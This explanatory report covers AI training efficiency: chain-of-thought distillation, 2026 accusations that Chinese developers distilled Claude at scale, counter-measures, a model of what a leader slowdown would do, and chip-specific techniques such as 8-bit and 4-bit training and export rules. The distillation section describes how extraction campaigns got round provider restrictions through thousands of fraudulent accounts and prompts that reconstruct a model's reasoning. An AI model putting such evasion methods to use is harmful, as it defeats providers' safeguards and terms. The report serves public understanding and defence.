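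However, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found in experiments with Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 students that the benefits of a stronger teacher can outweigh the mismatch, largely because it supplies more usable training examples. The paper recommends checking that distillation helps at all, then choosing the better-performing teacher if the difference between candidates is large.

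A smaller teacher can work well, which helps developers with little compute because many such models are free to download. Lambert notes that the teams behind the leading open reasoning datasets have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers. A frontier teacher is probably most useful in new areas where weaker models rarely succeed, such as research-level physics problems.

### Matching and passing the teacher

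Student models often stop improving before they match their teachers. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes runs across several models and tasks in which the loss stopped falling while large differences between student and teacher remained. The researchers suspect the cause is the student's limited ability to adapt, but they haven't established this.

A student can also do better than its teacher. Some students of Busbridge and colleagues reached a lower loss than the teachers they learned from. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) tries to produce this effect deliberately by changing the grade in on-policy distillation to

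A = [log p(y) − log q(y)] + (k − 1) × [log p(y) − log b(y)]

Here b(y) is the probability from a reference model, such as the student before distillation. With k above 1, training pushes the student past the teacher in the direction that the teacher differs from the reference. Suppose the reference gave a token a probability of 0.3, and both teacher and student now give it 0.6. The standard grade is zero, but with k = 1.25 it is +0.17, so the student keeps raising the probability. This consistently beat standard on-policy distillation in mathematics and coding. If the teacher hasn't moved in a useful direction from the reference, though, extrapolating will amplify its mistakes.

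To improve a model much beyond what distillation achieves, a developer needs to run its own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek didn't use reinforcement learning on the smaller models it distilled from R1, but expected that adding it would improve them substantially. It also thought that advances beyond existing abilities might still require stronger base models and larger reinforcement learning runs. According to Lambert, developers of open models use distillation mainly to give a model its first examples of a new kind of task, typically with about a million prompts. They then generate and filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning, which requires tasks, graders and a lot of compute. As this later training has grown, the share of a model's final performance that comes from distillation has fallen, and Lambert expects it to keep falling.

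## Distillation by Chinese developers and attempts to stop it

Anyone who can send questions to a closed model and save the answers can distil it, although the leading American companies restrict competitors from doing so. In 2026, American companies and officials accused several Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. If the accusers are right about how much this helped, some of what looks like Chinese efficiency comes from using models that American companies paid to train.

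### The accusations of 2026

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so it accused the three companies of breaking its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service. It attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using technical records and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity.

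The three companies wanted different things from Claude. MiniMax concentrated on coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot also collected data on image analysis and operating a computer. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, as the scoring system does in reinforcement learning. It also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer.

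A developer can use a closed model to get training tasks as well as answers to imitate. Anthropic believes some of the traffic was meant to produce tens of thousands of new reinforcement learning tasks, which developers otherwise have to build or buy.

Anthropic made further accusations in June and September. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, gives the June figure for Alibaba. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives the September figure for Alibaba, and *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figure for Moonshot.

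| Company | Claude exchanges | Anthropic's disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | February |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | February |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | September |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | February |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | June |
| Alibaba | over 151 million (May to July) | September |

Adding the rows wouldn't give a meaningful total, because the periods for Alibaba overlap and those for Moonshot may too. SCSP also warns that these are one company's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts.

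The US government took up the issue in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said distillation campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The State Department asked its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to TechRadar.

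On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as writing that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, according to MeriTalk.

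Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that the agencies valued the extracted capabilities in the billions and claimed that distillation had let DeepSeek understate its training cost, reported as $5.6 million. That figure covers only DeepSeek-V3's training run, so it would leave out the cost of training any teacher model.

Some of the evidence comes from Chinese researchers' publications. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B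 further. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with companies building software to automate it. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for Chinese manufacturers, but contain no instruction to distil American models. Companies mostly use distillation to make small models better at particular jobs. These findings show that the practice is common in China, but they are weak evidence on whether Moonshot or DeepSeek needed it to build their best models.

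### Terms of use, law and the Chinese replies

Distillation is not itself illegal, and developers worldwide use it. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that leading developers routinely apply to their own models, and the three agencies acknowledged the same in their advisory, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The restrictions come from contracts. OpenAI's terms limit the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training competing systems without its permission.

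At talks in Chengdu in July, the US Commerce Department warned Chinese regulators that collecting model output could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official who knew of the exchange. They were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. China's foreign ministry called the September accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to self-reliance.

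Lichtenberg (2026) describes a long-running debate over what counts as fraud and what is standard practice. SCSP bases the distinction on authorisation. It considers the offence to be using deception to get around a provider's restrictions, whatever the developer then does with the answers. The Shanghai researchers' project and a campaign through thousands of false accounts could use the same training method but obtain their data in very different ways.

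American companies also build products on Chinese open-weight models, as Hsiao reported. This isn't equivalent to distillation by SCSP's test, because a Chinese company that publishes its parameters has chosen to let others use them. But American companies still benefit from Chinese spending on training, so the compute savings do not all go to Chinese developers.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

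A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in its own answer. Neither provided a measurement of distillation's contribution.

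Anthropic's reported exchange counts give a rough estimate of how many tokens each developer collected from Claude. The examples DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1 averaged about 5,400 tokens. If each exchange with Claude was that long, DeepSeek would have collected 0.8 billion tokens, MiniMax 70 billion, and Alibaba about 800 billion from May to July. If each exchange contained 500 tokens, the totals would be about a tenth as large.

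DeepSeek's 0.8 billion tokens would be tiny next to the 33 trillion it used to pre-train V4-Pro, but that comparison understates their value, because Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved a model's reasoning with only 1,000 examples. Lambert's figure of about a million prompts for introducing a new kind of task is a better comparison. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are well below that figure, while MiniMax's 13 million are far above it. MiniMax's exchanges may cover far fewer tasks, however, because one coding task can take dozens of exchanges. At 50 exchanges per task, 13 million would cover 260,000 tasks.

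These volumes could plausibly have made a large difference to MiniMax's coding models and only a small one to DeepSeek's. They can't account for the base models, which the Chinese companies still had to pre-train on their own or rented chips.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because extraction at scale itself requires advanced chips. For simple fine-tuning on text, the numbers don't support this. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters once on MiniMax's 70 billion tokens would take

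6 × (32 × 10^9) × (70 × 10^9) ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

At the rental prices used throughout, that would cost between $16,000 and $75,000, which MiniMax could easily afford. Anthropic's argument is stronger for a developer that uses Claude's output to set up a long run of reinforcement learning, or that still needs to train a good base model. Chip restrictions can slow both kinds of training, even if they barely affect the copying.

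SCSP also compares the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. Based on approximate values read from a chart, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The agencies say the campaigns began in 2024, so the timing partly fits their account. But by November 2025 the gap had grown to about 9 points, even though the agencies say the distillation continued. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158.

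The gap both shrank and grew during the period of alleged distillation, so other factors must also affect it. SCSP itself cautions that "convergence does not establish causation" and acknowledges real Chinese engineering advances. Benchmark scores alone can't separate the effects of those advances from the effects of copying.

Analysts who credit Chinese engineering often cite forms of attention that require less compute. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers had cut the complexity of these calculations by an order of magnitude because they had too little compute to waste on inefficient methods. This explains how their models can handle long texts with little compute, but it explains less well how the models learned to solve hard coding problems, where Anthropic says the distillation was concentrated.

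Chinese progress may come partly from original research and partly from distillation. DeepSeek's published methods, including latent attention and GRPO, are advances that other developers have used. Distillation probably matters most for newer skills, such as long coding tasks, because leading developers spent heavily on private data and reinforcement learning to produce them.

### Counter-measures and their costs

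Closed developers can make their models harder to distil by hiding the written reasoning, as OpenAI has done since o1. This also prevents customers from checking how the model reached its conclusion or seeing where it went wrong. Hiding the reasoning is imperfect protection against distillation. DeepSeek asked Claude to produce reasoning for finished answers, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. OpenAI has since accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning. A reconstruction may not match what the model did, but a student model could still learn from it if the steps are sound.

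Providers can also look for unusual patterns of use. Anthropic has built classifiers that look for signs of distillation and for groups of accounts acting together. A request to act as an expert data analyst looks innocent on its own, but suspicious when it arrives in tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow skill. Yet a business that processes thousands of similar documents, or a researcher who tests a model on a large benchmark, can also produce repetitive traffic, so stricter detection causes more false alarms. It also requires closer surveillance of customers.

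Stricter checks on who opens an account create a similar problem. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because distillers exploited these most often. Many honest users in those groups are students, academics and small companies with little compute of their own, so the checks affect the people who most depend on access to someone else's model.

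Anthropic is also developing changes to its products and models that would make their answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers. This is hard because a clear, correct solution to a coding problem is useful to a customer for much the same reasons that it is useful for training a student model.

The most effective measure is to limit who can use the strongest models, or not to release them. Of the misuse cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, just one distillation case involved Claude Fable or the Mythos-class models. The others used older or less capable Claude models. Restrictions on the strongest models may explain this, but distillers may instead have had less time to use those models, or found cheaper ones good enough.

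Withholding a model adds to a follower's delay. If a follower needs three months after release to copy a skill, and the leader keeps the model private for six months, the follower will be at least nine months behind in that skill unless it finds another way to acquire it. But the leader earns nothing from selling the model during those six months, and a rival may release something just as good.

None of these measures recovers answers that a follower has already saved. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can keep the useful answers from expensive queries and train many models on them. A follower also does not always need a frontier teacher, since free models such as QwQ-32B can teach well too. Restrictions on frontier models should therefore matter most for skills that no open-weight model has yet acquired.

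### Whether the measures have widened the gap

Distillation continued at a large scale into the summer despite Anthropic's February measures. Anthropic's later figures for Alibaba work out to about 640,000 exchanges a day from late April to early June, and 1.6 million a day from May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million. Better detection might explain part of the increase.

By November there were signs that tougher safeguards had begun to work. Z.ai missed its planned release that month of its next large model, GLM-5.5, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters report, carried by The Business Times. One person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards were partly responsible. A person familiar with Moonshot said safeguards had slowed its work too.

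OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had become harder to copy, so Moonshot distilled from Google's and Meta's instead. It found those two companies' newest models to be attractive substitutes. Even if one company protects its own models, followers can keep copying similar skills as long as another strong provider's models are easier to distill. This is why Anthropic shares information about distillers with other developers and says that no company can solve the problem alone.

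On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If that holds up, a shortage of teacher data led Z.ai to an efficiency gain of its own, as a shortage of chips may have done for DeepSeek.

The evidence for a slowdown comes from a few anonymous people who described missed schedules, and companies miss schedules for many other reasons. A slowdown doesn't yet show up clearly in comparisons of released models. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and an open-weight model from Amazon 177 days behind. Moonshot probably did much of the work on K3.1 Pro before the latest safeguards, so any effect may only appear in its successor.

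The effect of safeguards against distillation will be hard to separate from that of a new US rule. Since 19 November, the rule has required data centres abroad to get a licence before they supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. Moonshot trains its models on rented chips overseas. If it lost that access completely, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4 at around mid-2027. The rule could also push GLM-5.5 into 2027. Attributing any such delays to the safeguards alone would overstate how well they work.

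### What would happen if the leaders slowed down

Some people who worry about advanced AI want the leading American companies to slow down together, even without an agreement with China, to allow more time for safety work. A common objection is that Chinese developers are only a few months behind and would overtake them. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that whether this objection holds depends on where the Chinese developers' progress comes from. They would rather ask how large the gap would be if the leaders slowed down.

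They divide Chinese capabilities into home-grown ones, which come from domestic compute, talent and data, and others that come from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased reinforcement learning environments, espionage, returning staff and the use of American models to help with research. If the leaders slow down, home-grown progress can continue, but a developer that relies on distillation has fewer new abilities to copy.

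A simple model shows why the current lag can't settle the question. Let g be the gap in points on some capability index, and let the follower's yearly progress be

h + c × g

Here h is home-grown progress and c is how quickly the follower copies what the leader already has. If the leader gains r points a year, the gap settles where both move at the same speed:

g = (r − h) / c

In a hypothetical example, a leader gains 10 points a year and has two followers. The copier gains 2 points a year from its own work (h = 2), plus 2 points a year for each point it is behind the leader (c = 2). The independent developer has h = 8 and c = 0.5. Both settle 4 points behind the leader, so an observer who measured only the lag would think them equally dangerous rivals.

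If the leader slows to 4 points a year, the copier closes to within 1 point and stays there, because it has less to copy as the gap shrinks. The independent developer overtakes the leader after about ten months. If the leader also blocks all copying, the copier falls steadily further behind, but the independent developer still overtakes the leader, after a year instead of ten months.

The numbers are invented, but they show why the dispute between the US official and the people who know the Chinese companies matters. If distillation is the main reason for China's progress, American companies could slow down and keep most of their lead, provided they protected their models. If it is one factor among several, a long slowdown would be riskier, and better safeguards would give them less extra time. Officials who emphasise distillation are therefore weakening a common argument against slowing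 down, perhaps unintentionally.

Home-grown and borrowed progress are less clearly separated in practice. Chinese engineers who use Claude to write code are doing their own research with American help, so losing access could reduce h as well as c. But a developer that can no longer copy has more reason to invest in its own methods. In 2024, the Shanghai researchers whom Reuters cites warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

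The effect of a slowdown also depends on what the leaders slow. If they keep training stronger models but stop releasing them, the leaders continue to advance while followers have no stronger models to distill. If they stop training but keep selling their current models, followers can keep distilling those models throughout the pause. Of the American contributions to Chinese progress, tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it plausibly matters a great deal and looks comparatively easy to fix. Moonshot's switch to Google and Meta suggests that stopping it would require nearly all the leading providers to act together.

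## Efficiency techniques tied to particular chips

Some techniques save time only on chips with particular features, so a developer can understand a technique and still gain nothing from it. How fast a chip trains a model depends on the number formats it supports, its memory, its links to other chips and the code available for it. Like well-tuned software, these techniques mostly save time without lowering the FLOP count, so estimates such as 3x or 10x a year leave the gains out. But developers pay for chip-hours, so the gains still affect what they can afford.

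### Number formats

Chips store each number in a fixed number of bits. Most developers used to train in 16-bit formats. Numbers with 8 or 4 bits take up less memory, and a chip can multiply them faster if it has circuits built for that format. Nvidia's data sheets give these peak speeds, in trillions of FLOP per second, for the A100 (2020), the H100 (2022, from the generation called Hopper) and the B200 (2024, from the generation called Blackwell):

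| Format | A100 | H100 | B200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
| 8-bit | no circuits | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| 4-bit | no circuits | no circuits | 9,000 |

(Nvidia often advertises figures twice as high, which assume that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero.)

DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At peak speed, 2,048 chips could do that in 60 days with A100s, 19 days with H100s in 16-bit, 9 days with H100s in 8-bit, or 2 days with B200s in 4-bit. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same peak speeds but slower links between chips. DeepSeek did most of the calculation in 8-bit, and the run took 54 days.

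No training run gets close to its chips' peak speed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, reports a training speed of 432 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, counting some attention calculations that the 6ND rule leaves out. That is 43.7% of the 16-bit peak but only 22% of the 8-bit peak. Meta reached 38% to 43% of the 16-bit peak when it trained Llama 3.1-405B on H100s without 8-bit numbers. The comparison is unfair to DeepSeek, because a mixture of experts spends far more time moving data than Meta's dense model does. Still, a format that doubles peak speed doesn't necessarily double training speed.

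Part of the loss came from calculations, including attention, that DeepSeek kept at 16-bit precision or higher because they are sensitive to rounding. The chips also sat idle for about 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step, waiting for other chips to finish. And DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to moving data.

### Making 8-bit training work

Short number formats can represent few values, so rounding errors are large. Software usually compensates by multiplying a whole table of numbers by one scaling factor so that the largest just fits, but a single unusually large number can then make the others inaccurate. For example, suppose a 4-bit format's only positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To store 0.1, 0.2 and 12, the software has to halve them all, and the two small numbers round to zero. If the small numbers have their own scaling factor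 of 30, they become 3 and 6, which the format stores exactly.

DeepSeek therefore gave each group of 128 intermediate results, and each block of 128 by 128 parameters, its own scaling factor. It also had to work around a flaw in the H800, which keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it adds up thousands of 8-bit products. This caused errors of nearly 2% in one test, so DeepSeek's code moves the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compared 8-bit and 16-bit training on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, and the losses stayed within 0.25% of each other. If a 2% difference in loss is worth 40% of the compute, as in the optimiser comparisons, a 0.25% difference is worth about 4%.

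A developer with A100s could copy all of this and save memory, but its chips wouldn't calculate any faster. At the same share of 16-bit peak speed that DeepSeek reached, V3's pre-training would take about 8.4 million A100-hours, compared with the 2.66 million H800-hours it took. Blackwell chips apply scaling factors to small groups of numbers in hardware, so developers who have them don't need that part of DeepSeek's workaround.

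Zhao and colleagues also invented an 8-bit format for sending data between chips that was more accurate than standard 8-bit formats, but they couldn't use it. Hopper chips have no circuits for it, and converting the data in software would have added 50% to 100% overhead to sending it.

### Memory and DeepSeek-V4's 4-bit parameters

When a model writes text, the chip has to read the active parameters from memory for every new token. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so reading the 13 billion active parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Flash takes about 4 milliseconds in 8-bit and 2 in 4-bit. When the chip serves many users at once, one reading can serve several of them. All the parameters also have to fit in memory. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, which would fill the memory of 40 H100s in 16-bit, 20 in 8-bit or 10 in 4-bit.

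DeepSeek stores V4's experts, which hold most of the parameters, in 4-bit. It switched to 4-bit during post-training. At each step, the software rounded the experts' parameters to 4 bits and then converted them back to 8 bits for the calculation, so the model learned to tolerate the rounding. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the conversion back to 8-bit lost nothing and that the existing 8-bit training software needed no changes. This method works on Hopper chips, though without the extra speed of multiplying in 4-bit, so the 4-bit parameters don't show that DeepSeek had obtained Blackwell chips, as some observers inferred.

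The 4-bit format can even slow older chips somewhat. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running the 284-billion-parameter model on four of AMD's MI250 accelerators, which have no 4-bit circuits. Together they have about 512 gigabytes of memory. The model would need 568 gigabytes in 16-bit, which is too much, but only about 284 in 8-bit. Storing the experts in 4-bit leaves still more memory for the text the model is working on, but the chips must then unpack the parameters and apply the scaling factors as they run, which is one of the main things that slow them down.

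Even "4-bit" covers more than one format. Nvidia has published its own version of V4-Flash, converted to a 4-bit format called NVFP4.

The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Zhao and colleagues give 516 kilobytes per token for Llama 3.1-405B and 70 kilobytes for DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reduces this to 890 bytes. A text of a million tokens would need 516 gigabytes, 70 gigabytes and less than one gigabyte, respectively. Most of this saving works on any chip, because it comes from storing less information per token and sharing it between layers. It may be most valuable to developers whose chips have little memory.

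### Links between chips

In a mixture of experts, each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. For V3 this took about as long as the calculation, so without a remedy the chips would have been idle about half the time. The H800 made the problem worse because Nvidia, to comply with US export rules, had cut the speed of the links between chips in the same machine from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second.

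DeepSeek changed both the software and the model. A scheduling method called DualPipe has each chip calculate with one batch of data while another is in transit, so nearly all communication happens during calculation. In the model, V3 chooses eight of 256 experts for each token, and DeepSeek spread those 256 experts over eight machines. In the worst case, a token would have to cross the slow links between machines eight times. DeepSeek halved this by limiting each token to experts on at most four machines, since the token moves over faster links within a machine. With this limit, the model can no longer always pick the eight experts that suit a token best.

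V4 has no such restriction, because DeepSeek found a better way to hide the communication. The method splits the experts into small groups, so that chips compute with one group while the data for the next arrives. When running a model, it is 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good code without the overlap, and up to 1.96 times as fast in uses such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. For V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough to hide the communication for 6.1 trillion FLOP per second of computation. A chip running at the H800's 8-bit peak would therefore need about 322 gigabytes per second, and a chip half as fast would need half that, so slow links are less of a handicap for slower chips.

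Faster links could make a much larger difference to how quickly a model writes. Zhao and colleagues calculated that the links between their machines limit V3 to at most 67 tokens per second for each user. The limit would be about 1,200 on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 Blackwell chips with fast links, though they stress that this figure is purely theoretical. Nvidia claims that V4-Pro delivers 30 times as much performance per watt on this system as on the older H200, at a similar speed for each user. That claim covers one way of using the chips and combines the effects of links, formats and software. But even a fraction of that advantage would matter for reinforcement learning, where the model has to write millions of long attempts.

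### Code written for one chip

Developers write the most important calculations as *kernels*, small programs tuned to a particular chip. A simple attention program writes a huge table of intermediate results to memory and reads it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough to stay in the chip's fastest memory, which helps on almost any chip. But FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of the H100's peak speed. In 2024, Shah and colleagues wrote FlashAttention-3 for Hopper, the H100's architecture. It uses hardware that copies data and multiplies matrices at the same time, and it reached 75%. The A100 lacks that hardware and can't run FlashAttention-3. Blackwell chips work differently again, so they needed another version.

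For V3, DeepSeek wrote some of its communication code in customised PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips. This code won't run on Huawei or AMD chips unless someone rewrites it. For V4, DeepSeek wrote most of its kernels in TileLang, a higher-level language that can also target Huawei's chips.

A badly tuned kernel can leave most of a good chip's capacity unused. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, tracked how fast V4-Pro ran on Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips after its release and recorded a 100-fold improvement in 26 days, presumably nearly all from software. Nvidia's users benefit most from this kind of work, because most engineers write for Nvidia first. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that developers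 tuned most software for running models to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and that adapting it to Huawei's chips took a long time and brought slow returns.

### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million paid for

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours for training the model: 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching it to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data.

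The quoted training cost also excludes staff, data and, for developers who buy it, hardware. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason by distilling a model from its R1 series, and the 5,000 hours don't include training that model. By the cost estimates in Zhao and colleagues' paper, a network like DeepSeek's for 2,048 chips would cost about $9 million, not including the GPUs, which is more than the quoted training cost.

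If DeepSeek divided its compute spending as OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax do, with 10% to 23% going to final runs, it would have spent about $19 million to $50 million on V3 beyond the final run. This is a rough guess, since DeepSeek hasn't published the split. The $5.6 million can fairly be compared with the cost of another model's final training run, but some people wrongly compared it with American companies' total budgets.

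### Running and training models on Huawei's chips

Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, now run DeepSeek's models for paying customers. On 1 December, DeepSeek released the software it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on the Ascend 950, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek's own figures cover two hours in which requests averaged about 98,000 tokens. The model typically began to answer in 277 milliseconds and then wrote about 138 tokens per second. The system had already processed and stored most of the input, which makes a quick start much easier. The figures don't include the number of chips the service needed.

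Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and a fault in one can stop the rest. DeepSeek tried to train on Huawei's chips before V4 but went back to Nvidia's because of poor chip quality, slow links and immature software, according to a summary of an article in The Register on the website 4o4-ai. Huawei says its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, according to *Part 2* of the newsletter aiproem's coverage of V4. DeepSeek hasn't disclosed which chips it used to train V4.

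The clearest success so far is in post-training. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training at that scale is a real test of the software, but pre-training needs much more hardware. Even 1,000 H100s running at 35% of their peak 16-bit throughput would take nearly eleven months to pre-train V4-Pro.

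DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on the Ascend 950, according to a Chinese newspaper cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) puts the training in 2027. If the training run succeeds, it will be much better evidence than anything available now.

Supply may be a bigger obstacle than speed. A Chinese research firm cited by TrendForce rates the Ascend 950PR between the H100 and the H200, and names production capacity as the main bottleneck. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) explains that only a fraction of the processors and memory stacks meet Huawei's target, so Huawei sells many variants and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. Shan and Patel still consider the software mature, and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's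 chips by 2028 or even 2027. One reason is that DeepSeek released versions of its main kernels for Ascend on 30 September. Other Chinese developers can also use these kernels, which saves them most of the work of writing their own.

### The export rules

US export rules rate a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of FLOP per second, by the number of bits in the format. The H100 scores about 15,800 in either 16-bit or 8-bit format, so a shorter format doesn't raise the rating by itself. The first rules, from October 2022, also depended on the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia could sell the H800, which had slower links, in China. The US barred those sales a year later.

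In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licences case by case to export chips to China if they have a performance score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies because it calculates as fast as the H100 and has a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The B200 scores 36,000, which is too high. Chinese companies could therefore get licensed chips with 8-bit circuits, but not Blackwell chips with 4-bit circuits.

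Until recently, Chinese companies could rent Nvidia hardware that they weren't able to buy (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). A US rule of 19 November closes this gap by treating large-scale remote access as an export. Cloud companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The rule also covers third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

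SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China despite these rules, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would be enough power for about a million H100s, each of which draws a little over a kilowatt including its share of the server. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond to the new rule by training at home and running their models abroad. Developers without smuggled or licensed Nvidia chips would then have to train on Chinese chips, which are weakest at training.

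### What carries over to other chips

Most of the techniques in this section have one part that works anywhere and another that depends on the hardware.

| Technique | Useful on any chip | Depends on the chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storing less information per token | Memory saving | Tuned kernels |
| 8-bit training | Smaller storage | Extra speed, which needs 8-bit circuits |
| 4-bit parameters | Smaller storage | Extra speed, which needs 4-bit circuits |
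| Limiting tokens to four machines | Little | A remedy for slow links |
| Calculating while data is in transit | The method | The code, and how much time it saves |
| FlashAttention | Working in blocks | Version 3, which needs Hopper |

### Whether restrictions lead to efficiency

Export controls may have made Chinese developers more efficient by forcing them to work with limited hardware. There is good evidence that this happened with the communication techniques, because Zhao and colleagues state that they designed V3 around the H800's slow links. They also built a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but deployed only a little over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

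The evidence is weaker for 8-bit training, since the H800 handles 8-bit numbers as fast as the H100 does. A shortage of chips gave DeepSeek a reason to use the format, but American companies also want to spend less on chips, and they may have used it without publishing. Many of DeepSeek's other techniques only make up for ways the H800 is slower than the H100. Its engineers could have worked on something else if they had been able to buy H100s. The memory savings in V4 and V4.1 are advances on any hardware, but DeepSeek published the methods, so its richer rivals can use them too.

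But each new generation of chips may also bring gains that restricted developers can't use. A B200's peak speed is 2.3 times an H800's when both use 8-bit, and 4.5 times if the B200 can train in 4-bit while the H800 stays in 8-bit. In 2025, Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model in 4-bit on 10 trillion tokens, and it performed nearly as well as an 8-bit version. The real advantage will be smaller than 4.5x, for the same reasons that DeepSeek-V3's training reached only 22% of its chips' 8-bit peak speed.

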